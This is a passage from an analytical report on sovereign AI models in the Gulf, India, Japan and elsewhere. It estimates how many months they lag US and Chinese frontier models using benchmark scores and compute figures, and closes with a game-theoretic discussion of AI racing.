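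The page also omits Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which the technical report includes in its table for the 32-billion-parameter model. Qwen scored 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than 20 points above MoVA, though neither model is frontier-class. MoVA may still be the better choice for someone who needs a fast model on modest hardware, because Qwen activates about six times as many parameters per token.

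### Falcon

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research body in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in 2023, when it was one of the largest open models. Its recent models are much smaller. The newest general one appears to be Falcon H1R 7B, which Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) dates to 5 January. TII claims it beats some larger open models despite having only 7 billion parameters. This is a claim about efficiency, and a model this small is not an attempt to match the frontier. TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) announced a family of three Arabic models on the same day.

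Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index for the first half of 2026 nevertheless names the Middle East as the most mature region for sovereign AI, with the UAE in the lead. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, Counterpoint credited the UAE's position to Falcon H1, although it also mentioned MBZUAI's contribution. The ranking measures how far countries build and control their own models, so a small model trained at home can count for more than a strong foreign one. The UAE could therefore be "first in sovereign AI" regardless of where K2 Horizon ranks among the world's models.

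### Saudi Arabia

HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, offers ALLaM, a model family that the Saudi Data and AI Authority first introduced. Arab News' *Tech company Humain to launch Allam, first Saudi-developed Arabic AI model* (2025) presented it as the first foundation model developed from scratch in the country, but not every ALLaM model is necessarily trained from scratch. The model card of *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview* describes two approaches, training from scratch and continued training of existing open models. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained from scratch.

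ALLaM has a narrower purpose than a frontier model. The 34-billion-parameter version powers HUMAIN Chat, an Arabic chatbot that accepts speech in several dialects and lets users switch between Arabic and English. HUMAIN says that it hosts the service entirely in Saudi Arabia and complies with the country's data protection law. A ministry can check both claims, and neither depends on the model's rank in any index.

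In September 2026 HUMAIN presented a much larger model, humain-m3, developed with the Chinese company MiniMax. MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Launches 428B-Parameter Arabic AI Model With Minimax* (2026) reports that it has 428 billion parameters and that its pre-training included more than a trillion tokens of native Arabic text. MiniMax's M3 also has 428 billion parameters, according to the table of rivals in the K2 Horizon report. HUMAIN plans to release the weights under MiniMax's licence. The matching size, name and licence suggest that humain-m3 is MiniMax-M3 with a great deal of extra Arabic training.

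A trillion tokens is a lot of extra training, more than half of what the Abu Dhabi team used in its whole second stage. So the project is some evidence of skill in Saudi Arabia, depending on how much of the work HUMAIN's staff did. humain-m3 remains a research preview and has no independent score. MiniMax-M3's score of 19 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index is probably a rough guide to humain-m3's general ability, although heavy training in one language can lower scores in others.

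HUMAIN also works with several foreign suppliers. Mistral (2026) announced a collaboration with the company in August to support sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia and the wider region, and Middle East AI News lists a separate project with Cohere on Arabic models. Because Saudi Arabia buys from French, Canadian and Chinese developers and runs everything on domestic machines, no single supplier can easily cut it off. This is a sensible form of independence for a country with money and data centres, but Saudi Arabia still depends on foreign developers for the next generation of models.

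State money funds most of these projects. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) describes large initiatives by state-backed entities in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Iran, by contrast, mainly adapts other countries' open models, according to Counterpoint.

### India

Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, has the strongest claim to a home-built Indian model. It presented two models in February 2026, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and ETV Bharat's *Sarvam AI And BharatGen Unveil Their Latest AI Models* (2026) reports that Sarvam trained both completely in India. NVIDIA (2025) lists the architecture of an earlier Sarvam model, Sarvam-M from May 2025, as Mistral Small, which comes from the French company Mistral. Sarvam thus moved from adapting a foreign model to training its own, as the Abu Dhabi institute did between K2 Think and K2 Think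 V2. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar told Business Today (2026) that the goal had always been to develop as much of the necessary knowledge as possible in-house.

The government supplied much of the computing power. Sarvam used chips from the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million, so this is a little over $1 billion). CIOL reports that Nvidia and the Indian data centre company Yotta also supported the training. A government Press Information Bureau document lists Sarvam among 12 organisations the programme chose to develop Indian models, and values the support for Sarvam at 246.72 crore rupees, or roughly $26 million.

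BharatGen, a consortium of Indian universities, received 989 crore rupees, four times as much. Its model, Param2, which it developed with Nvidia, has only 17 billion parameters. The size of a grant is therefore a poor guide to the size of the resulting model, although the comparison isn't quite fair to BharatGen, because it has to cover 22 Indian languages as well as images or sound, and because a grant can pay for several years of work.

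Sarvam's models are for government services and companies that work in Indian languages, with features such as voice interfaces and document processing. Kumar also calls the larger one "competitive". According to AskFuzz, the company is now building a more ambitious model, again from scratch, with more than a trillion parameters, for coding, cybersecurity and scientific simulation. It would be about as large as Mistral Large 4 and India's first real attempt to match the leaders' models. The parameter count is only evidence of ambition until the model exists and someone outside the company has tested it.

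Other Indian companies use the word "sovereign" more loosely. In October 2026 Gnani.AI published a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in detail and states in the abstract that it starts from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. The model is sovereign in the sense that an Indian company can run and change it without permission, but the pre-training expertise behind it is American.

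### Japan

Japan's largest AI project has not produced a model yet. The government will give up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years to a consortium under SoftBank, starting with 387.3 billion yen in the 2026 fiscal year, and further payments depend on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). Noetra, the company that will do the work, began full-scale development in July. It plans to use 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips (Hsiao, 2026, *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project*), nearly three times as many chips as South Korea's frontier programme.

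Noetra's aim differs from South Korea's, since it wants a model that can control robots and factory equipment as well as handle text. Japanese manufacturers have valuable data for this, but Asia Times points out that Noetra must combine its members' data without exposing their trade secrets to one another. If the project succeeds, the Intelligence Index would leave much of the model's value unmeasured, because none of the index's nine tests involves a physical machine.

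Japan's industry ministry worries that Japanese companies build on foreign models. In its earlier support programme, GENIAC, four of the ten companies that used existing models chose Chinese ones, according to HeadTopics' *経産省、国産AI開発へ5年で1兆円超支援へ 海外依存脱却狙う*. The main fear is that foreign AI will absorb manufacturing know-how. That fear is reasonable for a service that runs on a foreign company's servers, but much less so for a downloaded model running on a Japanese company's own machines, because the model doesn't need to send anything back to its developer.

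Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, is also only beginning to train its own model. Its Namazu models are versions of Meta's and DeepSeek's models with extra training for Japanese, and its Fugu service combines other companies' models, including American ones. On 26 October it announced Sawara, which it will train from scratch. HeadTopics' *Sakana AIが独自大規模言語モデル開発へ「Sawara」事前学習開始* (2026) reports that pre-training of a small version should start in December, and that the company hopes to publish the weights in spring 2027. A larger version would have several hundred billion parameters or more.

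Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, gives independence as the main reason. Realtid's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina* reports his view that Japan cannot take access to American and Chinese models for granted in security work. Sakana signed a research agreement with the defence ministry in July, and Ha says public bodies often want to see the training data and install a model locally. Neither of these requirements calls for a frontier model, though a defence ministry would presumably prefer one.

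Japan's established companies mostly build smaller models:

- SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions develops the Sarashina series. NICT (2026), a Japanese research institute that works with the company on safety, describes the goal as the best performance in Japanese "among domestic LLMs". That wording excludes every foreign rival.
- Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, makes the PLaMo models. One of the newest, which it presents in Preferred Networks' *plamo-3-translate*, does only translation. The company calls it frontier-class, and for a specialised model that should mean a comparison with the leading general models on translation alone.
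- Fujitsu announced PHOTON on 4 December 2026. It is a design that processes text in larger units of meaning instead of comparing every token with every other, and Fujitsu used it to train a 35-billion-parameter model from scratch.

Mynavi News' *富士通がAIアーキテクチャ「Fujitsu Kozuchi PHOTON」開発、精度を維持しながら推論性能は約10倍* (2026) reports Fujitsu's own comparison of its model with Google's Gemma 4 26B. The Fujitsu model scored higher on 21 of 26 benchmarks, and its geometric mean was 56.5% against 37.6%. A geometric mean, here the 26th root of the product of the 26 scores, is very sensitive to low scores. If a model with a mean near 40% dropped from 20% to 1% on one test, its geometric mean would fall by about 4 points, while an ordinary average would fall by less than 1. Scoring higher on 21 tests suggests that the lead is real, but the 19-point gap may exaggerate it. Nobody outside Fujitsu has tested the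 model yet.

The more useful result could be a method for converting existing open models to the same design. Fujitsu says this let two American models process long texts 9 to 11 times as fast with about the same accuracy. If so, a Japanese company that runs foreign models would need far fewer foreign chips, although it would still depend on foreign models and chips.

### Russia, Israel and Singapore

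Russia has two main developers, the state-controlled bank Sber and the internet company Yandex. In November 2025, Sber released GigaChat 3 Ultra, a 702-billion-parameter open-weight model that it said it had trained from scratch. Yandex released YandexGPT 5 Pro in February 2025, having started its training from the weights of an Alibaba Qwen model.

In 2024, Israel's AI21 Labs built Jamba 1.5 Large, which has 398 billion parameters. Jamba combines attention with a less compute-intensive way of carrying information forward through a text. AI21 sold it mainly to companies that need to process long documents. The models it released the following year were mostly much smaller.

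Singapore's SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, developed by AI Singapore, a national research programme. The first versions were small models that the team trained from scratch. In 2025 the team built version 4 on Google's Gemma 3 and then also on Alibaba's Qwen3, so Singapore put language coverage ahead of training its own base model.

It is worth checking for newer versions of these models before quoting them. None of the three countries had a model near the top of the Intelligence Index in October 2026. Any of their models that Artificial Analysis had scored on version 4.3.2, the version used before the tests changed, were below the Large 4 preview's 38 points.

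### How the language models do in their own languages

Only a few of these projects, mainly K2 Horizon's flagship and Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model, have the stated aim of matching the leading models. Most of the others are meant to serve a language, an industry or a government that wants control, so a low general score doesn't mean they have failed. A fair test of a model built for Arabic is whether it handles Arabic better than the available alternatives.

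The UAE government ran a test of roughly this kind. Its artificial intelligence office scored models on their grasp of Emirati culture, dialects and values. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gemini Named Most Culturally Aligned AI in UAE’s First-of-its-Kind Index* reports that Google's Gemini came first. TRENDS MENA lists the rest of the top five as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Cohere and Grok. All five are American except Cohere, which is Canadian. If either of the Emirati models Falcon and Jais took part, it finished sixth or lower on the subject where it should have the greatest advantage. The government had reason to prefer a different result, which makes this one more believable.

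The test is out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro won it, and the UAE has since released K2 Horizon and Jais 3, an Arabic model family that Abu Dhabi developers built on K2 Horizon. WAM's *MBZUAI, Inception42 launch Jais 3 Arabic AI models* (2026) reports that the largest Jais 3 model matches the strongest open models on Arabic understanding and beats them on agentic tasks. The developers ran this comparison themselves and left out closed models such as Gemini, but they published their 24 Arabic benchmarks, so anyone can run Gemini, Claude and GPT on the same questions.

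HUMAIN makes a bolder claim for humain-m3, but reports of that claim differ. MENA Startup Digest says the model beat the other "frontier models" that HUMAIN tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks, while Middle East AI News describes the rivals as "frontier Arabic systems". The first version would mean that humain-m3 beat the world's leading models in Arabic, and the second might mean only that it beat other Arabic specialists. Neither report names the rivals.

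*UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, an outside study, tested the model through the HUMAIN Chat website because HUMAIN doesn't publish that version's weights. It found strong results in dialects, reasoning and safety. It tested no other chatbots, so it is evidence that ALLaM is good at Arabic but not that ALLaM is better than Gemini.

Gnani's Indian model shows why language has to be part of the test. An English-centred tokenizer splits Indian words, like Latvian ones, into many pieces. Raj and colleagues added 32,000 entries to Nvidia's vocabulary, which cut the average from 3.5 tokens per word to 2.2 in eight Indian languages. The same number of tokens therefore covers about 60% more text. Many people type Indian languages in Latin letters, and they benefit less because romanised text takes 1.8 times as many tokens as native script, or 2.6 times for Tamil.

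The team then used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, rewarding the model for correct answers in mathematics and science and for following instructions. These rewards didn't require the model to answer in the language of the question. On a test in which the model has to find an answer in an Indian-language passage, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The model probably still understood the passages, since its accuracy was higher on the few questions it answered in the right script.

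The released model gained 5.2 points on the team's combined score for Indian languages and lost 1.7 points on its English score. An experimental version with a reward for answering in the right language gained 14.6 points and lost 5.4, but the team didn't release it. It helps buyers that the team published these results, because the same week of training can improve a model's score on an English reasoning test and make the model much worse for Hindi speakers. A ministry should ask for results from the exact version it will receive.

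### Judging the models built for control

Some governments accept a weaker model in return for control, and Japan is trying to find out how much weaker domestic models would be in daily work. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes putting three Japanese models (NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and PLaMo 2.0 Prime) into the government's internal chatbot on a Japanese cloud service. The agency wants feedback from civil servants to improve the models, and government purchases to create steady demand for them.

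A trial like this is better evidence of a model's usefulness to a ministry than any public benchmark, provided staff can compare the domestic models with foreign ones on the same tasks. If they only see domestic models, the trial can show which of the three is best but not what the country gives up by not using foreign ones. "Domestic" is a loose label, because Fujitsu developed the Takane series with Canada's Cohere.

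Fujitsu now sells software that avoids part of this choice. A strong outside model plans the work from an abstract description, and a private model on the customer's own machines handles the confidential data. Mynavi News reported that in one coding example, this cut the tokens processed by the outside model by about 87%. The customer can also switch off the outside connection, but the private model then has to do the planning too, so a buyer who cares about independence should test it in that mode.

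## How far behind these models are, and why

A government that accepts a weaker domestic model in return for control would want to know how far behind that model is. Its capability lag is the number of months between its release and that of the first American model with the same score, on a scale that covers several years. The lag behind China is calculated the same way, using the first Chinese model with that score.

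### Turning a score into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index is suited to measuring how far behind a model is because Epoch AI publishes scores, 90% ranges and release dates for models since 2023. Mistral Medium 3.5, released on 28 April 2026, scores 142.5. The first American model at that level was OpenAI's o1 (142.7), released on 17 December 2024, 16 months before Medium 3.5. The first Chinese model at that level was an Alibaba Qwen3 model released in July 2025, nine months before Medium 3.5.

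The score is uncertain, ranging from 139.7 to 145.3. At the top of that range, the first American model to match it would be o3, from April 2025, for a lag of 12 months. At the bottom, it is still o1. The leaders' scores rise in jumps, so a small change in a score can change the lag by several months or not at all.

The table has no score for Motif 3 or Mistral Large 4, so each needs a stand-in model that has an Epoch score and did about equally well on the same version of the Intelligence Index.

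Motif 3's score on Epoch's scale can be estimated from DeepSeek V4 Pro's. In July the Motif 3 preview scored 44 on the Intelligence Index, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Seoul Shinmun (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro has 149.2 points on Epoch's scale. The first American model to reach that level was GPT-5, on 7 August 2025, about 11 months before Motif announced its result. The finished Motif 3 scored 47 on the Intelligence Index in August, between the Chinese models MiniMax-M3 (45 points, 147.8 on Epoch's scale) and GLM-5.2 (53 points, 152.0), which also suggests about 149 on Epoch's scale.

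The best model for estimating Large 4's score on Epoch's scale is the August version of the same DeepSeek model, which scored 155.2 on that scale and 23 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Large 4 also scored 23 on the index at medium effort, and its preview scored 25, so its score on Epoch's scale would be about 155 or slightly higher. GPT-5.3 Codex passed 155.2 on 5 February 2026, eight months before the Large 4 preview.

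Scores from the older 4.3 series suggest a longer lag. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Motif 3 scored 23, 25 and 33.6 in that series, and about 143, 149 and 149 on Epoch's scale. A straight line fitted to those three models puts the Large 4 preview at about 152 on Epoch's scale, a level that Gemini 3 Pro passed in November 2025. That would make the lag nearly 11 months.

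| Model | Epoch score | Behind the first American model | Behind the first Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | 142.5 | 16 months (12 to 16) | 9 months (6 to 15) |
| Motif 3 preview (July 2026) | about 149 | 11 months (8 to 13) | 4 months (2 to 6) |
| Mistral Large 4 preview (October 2026) | about 155 | 8 months (7 to 11) | 3 months (3 to 5) |

The ranges come from Epoch's 90% range for each model or its bridge, and for Large 4 also from the older index scores. They are probably too narrow, because two models that tie on one index may not tie on the other. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If DeepSeek's Epoch score is too high for that reason, Large 4's estimate is also too high, and the true lag is longer than eight months.

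A model's lag in months can depend on whether it is calculated from release dates or from point gaps. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. Comparisons between countries should use one method throughout.

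### Motif's three to five months

Motif said in July that it had narrowed the gap with the world's leading models to between three and five months. A model five months behind on 21 July would have to match the best American model of late February, GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2 points. Motif's estimated score of 149 is about 7 points below that, and even the top of its range, 151.2, is 5 points below.

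Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released the same week, does fit the description. It scored 157.3 points, and the first American model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, a little over four months earlier.

Motif's figure is a good estimate of its lag behind China. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus reached Motif's level on 31 March, almost four months before the announcement. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Motif tied with, was three months old at the time, which may be where the claim came from. "Leading models" was the wrong description, because the leading models were American.

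A country's rank doesn't show how far its models are behind the leader's. In late August, Artificial Analysis called South Korea's third place "clear" (Kim, 2026), but the country's best model was then about a year behind the United States.

### What the leading labs have not released

All these lags are measured from the day a leading model became public, but its developer had it earlier. According to BCG, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was delaying the release of Claude Mythos so that the US government and selected companies could prepare for the model's hacking abilities. A version with built-in safeguards followed in June. Using the release date therefore places that model's abilities at least two months too late, and more if one counts the time between the end of training and the announcement.

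The delay mattered less for general ability than for security work. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April, scores 161.7 on Epoch's scale. Claude Fable 5, apparently the public version of Anthropic's model, scores 162.5. So customers could buy most of that general ability from OpenAI while Anthropic held its model back.

Labs behind the frontier also have unreleased models, but they seem to hold them back for less time. Motif published a score for an unfinished preview, and Mistral opened its preview three weeks before it finished training. A startup that needs customers or a place in a government competition has good reasons to show its work early. When comparing the labs' in-house models, it is probably reasonable to add at least two months to the gap, which would put Large 4 about ten months behind at release instead of eight.

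### Chips

서 (2026) reports in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입* that Motif had 30 developers and about 700 chips from the government, and that it produced its preview about five months after joining the competition. Running nonstop for five months, those chips would provide about 2.5 million chip-hours, less than half of what Mistral used for Large 4. If both companies got 30% of their chips' peak speed, Motif used at most about 7 × 10^24 operations and Mistral used about 15 × 10^24.

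Epoch AI has estimates for some of the leaders, which allow a comparison of four models at nearly the same level of ability:

| Model | Released | Epoch score | Training compute (10^24 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (United States) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 66 (speculative) |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | April 2026 | 149.2 | 9.7 |
| Motif 3 preview (South Korea) | July 2026 | about 149 | about 7 |

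The three later models needed between a seventh and an eleventh of GPT-5's compute. Training methods improve so fast that, by another estimate from Epoch AI, developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. This gives a simple formula for the lag that a shortage of chips should cause. If a follower has $k$ times less compute than the leader used to reach some level first, and knows the same methods, then

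$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 6}$$

For $k = 10$ the answer is about 15 months. Motif had roughly that handicap and took 11 months, somewhat better than expected from its chips alone. Moonshot had an even larger handicap with Kimi K2.5 and came within 2 points of GPT-5 in less than six months. Tuning to benchmarks may explain some of Moonshot's advantage, but probably not all of it.

Mistral's lag behind China is harder to blame on chips, because Epoch's compute figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is lower than the estimate above for Mistral's Large 4. Mistral's Pierre Stock did say, according to Qubit, that the company had used a third to half as much computing capacity as its Chinese competitors. He may have meant newer Chinese models, or all the computing power a company has for experiments as well as the final run. Compute figures for finished models leave out those experiments, which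 developers use to find out which methods work.

The largest American runs use far more compute. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations. Mistral's 4,000 chips would need about five years to do that many, and Motif's 700 about thirty. To finish in three months, a developer would need some 85,000 chips of the same generation. But results also depend on how well a developer uses its compute. Grok 4 scored 3 points less than GPT-5, which came out a month later and used about an eighth of the compute by Epoch's estimates. Epoch calls both estimates speculative.

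### Money and people

BCG estimates that the top American technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, against $63 billion for their Chinese counterparts, and will probably spend more than $800 billion in 2026. Mistral's €3 billion funding round in September equals less than two days of the American companies' projected 2026 spending. Not all of that spending is for AI, and most of the AI portion is for serving customers, but the companies can also train models in the same data centres.

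Most of the Chinese labs' best models this year have been four to seven months behind, though China has about an eighth of America's AI computing power, by an estimate that BCG cites. This suggests a country doesn't need equal spending to stay close, but it may need several strong labs that learn from one another. BCG says Chinese labs can build directly on each other's work because they release their models' weights openly. Mistral has no French rival of similar strength to learn from, and the Korean teams competed for the same government chips.

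Revenue may come to matter more than investors, because a company that earns money can keep training models after investors lose interest. Mistral's annualized revenue was above $400 million in February, and its chief executive expects it to pass $1 billion by the end of the year.

The effect of losing researchers is harder to measure. BCG names capital and talent as the main reasons the United States has kept its lead. Motif matched a Chinese model from three months earlier with a team of 30, so an American company could do it serious damage by hiring five of them. South Korea's new frontier programme sets aside 25 billion won for talent, about half a percent of the programme's budget. Divided among 30 people for a year, that is roughly $620,000 each, probably less than a leading lab would offer the best of them.

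Researchers also move the other way. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, so American companies in effect trained Europe's strongest team. London has benefited less because many of its best researchers, though they never left the city, work on Google's Gemini.

### What helps followers catch up

Followers benefit from the sixfold yearly saving in compute mainly because others publish their work. Open weights help most, since a team can download a model, see exactly which design works at full scale, and test its own methods on it before paying for a large run.

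Open weights also allow distillation without anyone's permission. The Abu Dhabi team that built K2 Horizon used Kimi K3 as one of its teachers and released its flagship seven weeks after Kimi K3 came out. Kimi K3 was already more than four months behind the leading American models, so a model equal to it would have been six months behind at K2 Horizon's release. But K2 Horizon scored about the same as MiniMax-M3 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which implies a lag of over a year.

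In general, a developer who only distils lags by at least as much as the teacher model, plus the time needed to generate the examples and train on them, and can only shorten that lag further by doing original work.

The supply of open models could also end. SemiAnalysis points out that a lab that opens its models today may stop doing so, and that a user who needs to keep everything in-house could be stuck in 2028 with a model from 2027. Meta has already made this switch. Its Llama models were the base for thousands of startups and research groups until April 2026, when it released its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model.

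Efficient designs help a team with few chips more directly. Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters and activates only 13 billion per token, yet its preview tied with a DeepSeek model several times its size. But an efficient design shortens the lag only until the leaders adopt one that is as good. Less than a month later, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, 5 points above the finished Motif 3. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that this score was one point behind that of a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters.

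### What the announced money would buy by 2027

South Korea's plan includes 10,000 Vera Rubin chips. Assuming each does three times the training work of a current B200, they would be equivalent to 30,000 B200s. A three-month run on all of them, again at 30% of peak speed, would take about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which is 12 times the estimate for Large 4 and about 26 times the one for Motif 3.

The leaders will be growing in the meantime. Suppose a leading lab used $F$ operations for its best model $T$ years before the Korean model is finished, and its runs grow by a factor $g$ each year. With $f$ operations for the Korean run, the earlier formula becomes

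$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln(F g^{T} / f)}{\ln(6g)}$$

For a Korean model finished in late 2027, the results depend heavily on which American model is the starting point:

| Starting point for the leaders | Runs double every year | Runs quadruple every year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 months | 8 months |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 13 months | 16 months |

Doubling matches the growth in American capital spending from 2025 to 2026, though twice the money buys more than twice the computing power because chips are improving. GPT-5 seems the better starting point because it scored higher than Grok 4. So the plausible range is perhaps three to eight months, compared with 11 months for Motif's preview. However, the formula leaves out skill and assumes that the chips arrive on time and that a single team uses all of them. Splitting them between two companies would add about three months.

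Mistral could afford a similar number of chips. South Korea has budgeted about $285,000 per chip, including supporting infrastructure. At that price, €3 billion would buy roughly 12,000 chips, but only if Mistral spent nothing on staff or on serving customers. Japan's plan for 27,500 Rubin chips would cut the calculated lag by another four or five months if all of them were used to train a language model.

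At the Korean price, half of the 2026 American capital spending would buy 1.4 million chips, 140 times South Korea's purchase. The formula depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so a follower with a tiny fraction of the leaders' chips can stay within a year of them. For the same reason, closing the last few months is extremely expensive. The Korean and French money looks like enough to stay less than a year behind, but far too little to catch up.

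### Has the lag shortened since 2024?

Mistral is the only developer outside the United States and China with enough models on Epoch's scale to show a trend.

| Mistral model | Released | Months behind the first American model | Points behind the leader at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | February 2024 | 11 | 5 |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 4 | 3 |
| Large 2, updated | November 2024 | 6 | 8 |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | 8 | 12 |
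| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 16 | 19 |
| Large 4 preview | October 2026 | 8 (estimate) | 11 (estimate) |

The lag was shortest in the summer of 2024, grew to 16 months by the spring of 2026, and halved with Large 4. The early figures are very rough because the best models then had such similar scores that the 90% range for Large 2's score is consistent with any lag from 1 to 16 months. The point gaps are more reliable for 2024, and by that measure Large 4 is further behind than Large 2 was.

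An eight-month lag is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. Epoch finds that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks. Five more models took first place between GPT-5.3 Codex and the Large 4 preview.

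Mistral's rank among all models fell too, at least until 2025. Large ranked third of the 43 models Epoch AI tracked when it came out (Epoch AI, *Mistral Large*), and Medium 3 ranked 25th of 115 (Epoch AI, *Mistral Medium 3*). Its rank fell partly because more companies were releasing more models.

Open-weight models, the best of which are now mostly Chinese, have fallen slightly further behind. Epoch AI's figure for their average lag in 2026 is four months, up from three months in an earlier measurement.

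The lag of the best model from any third country has shortened during 2026, from 16 months in April to 11 in July and about 8 in October. Most of that improvement came from two companies that each trained a much better model than before, so it could easily reverse. A lag also grows by a month every month until the developer releases something better. By early December, Large 4's lag had reached ten months and Motif 3's was close to sixteen.

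The leaders improved unusually fast in that time. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 points in November, about 6 above Epoch's trend line and about 19 ahead of Large 4. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. If that still holds, Fable can handle tasks about 14 times as long as Large 4 can.

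## Whether other countries' models change the race between the United States and China

A French or Korean model that trails the leaders by eight or eleven months could still affect them by making them hurry. A race here means a contest in which developers or governments take less care than they otherwise would because they want to be first. Companies that compete on price or speed aren't racing unless one of them skips a safety test to win.

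*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gains by pressing ahead if the other side slows down, and loses by slowing down if the other side presses ahead, so both race whatever they would have preferred. The paper rejects this reasoning, arguing that winning may be worth less than it seems and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. President Trump expressed the pro-racing view after President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On Epoch's scale, most of the best Chinese models this year were only four to seven months behind.

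### The race as a game

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple, solvable model of this kind of contest. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

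A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. $\mu$ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If $\mu = 1$, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the weakest possible team to the strongest.

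The easiest case is the one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All $n$ teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability $1/n$. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than watching a rival win. The price is an extra risk $\varepsilon$ of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. Nobody wants to change when gain and price are equal:

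$$\frac{s e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{e n}$$

Safety can't exceed 1, so there is no risk once $\mu$ reaches $en$. Below that, the risk of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$.

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, the same reasoning gives a safety level of $x/(en - e + 1)$, so the weakest teams take the fewest precautions. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins and chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the runner-up. At that level, the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its own precautions to overtake the leader.

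With $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, the risk of disaster is:

| What the teams know | Formula for the risk (small $\mu$) | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$ | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Their own capability | $1 - \frac{\mu n}{(n+1)(en-e+1)}$ | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | $1 - \frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}$ | 67% | 75% | 83% |

These percentages follow from harsh assumptions and are not forecasts. Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk. With $e = 0.5$ and no information, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero, but five teams still run a 60% risk.

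Adding a team raises the danger both when teams know no one's capability and when they know everyone's. It can lower the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than recklessness, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. This exception is small, because at full enmity five teams are safer than two only when $\mu$, the importance of skill relative to recklessness, exceeds about 7, and by then the risk is already below 3%.

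### Whether a country months behind counts as a team

The game draws every team's capability from the same range, so a newcomer is as likely to win as any other team. No developer in France or South Korea has an equal chance in 2026. A fairer test is whether a developer could win by giving up all its precautions. In the game, doing so raises a team's score by at most one unit, so a team more than one unit behind loses even if it takes no precautions.

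Nobody seems to have measured how many months one unit is worth. One clue is that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos for about two months in spring 2026 so that others could prepare for it. If all precautions together delayed a leading lab by three months, a rival within three months of the leader would count as a team. Mistral Large 4, eight months behind when its preview came out, would not count, and neither would most Chinese models. The leading American companies would count, since the lead has changed hands every few weeks. But if careful development takes a year longer than reckless development, Large 4 and Motif 3 are both in the race. The answer therefore depends on the unknown length of this delay, and followers matter more when the leaders take more care.

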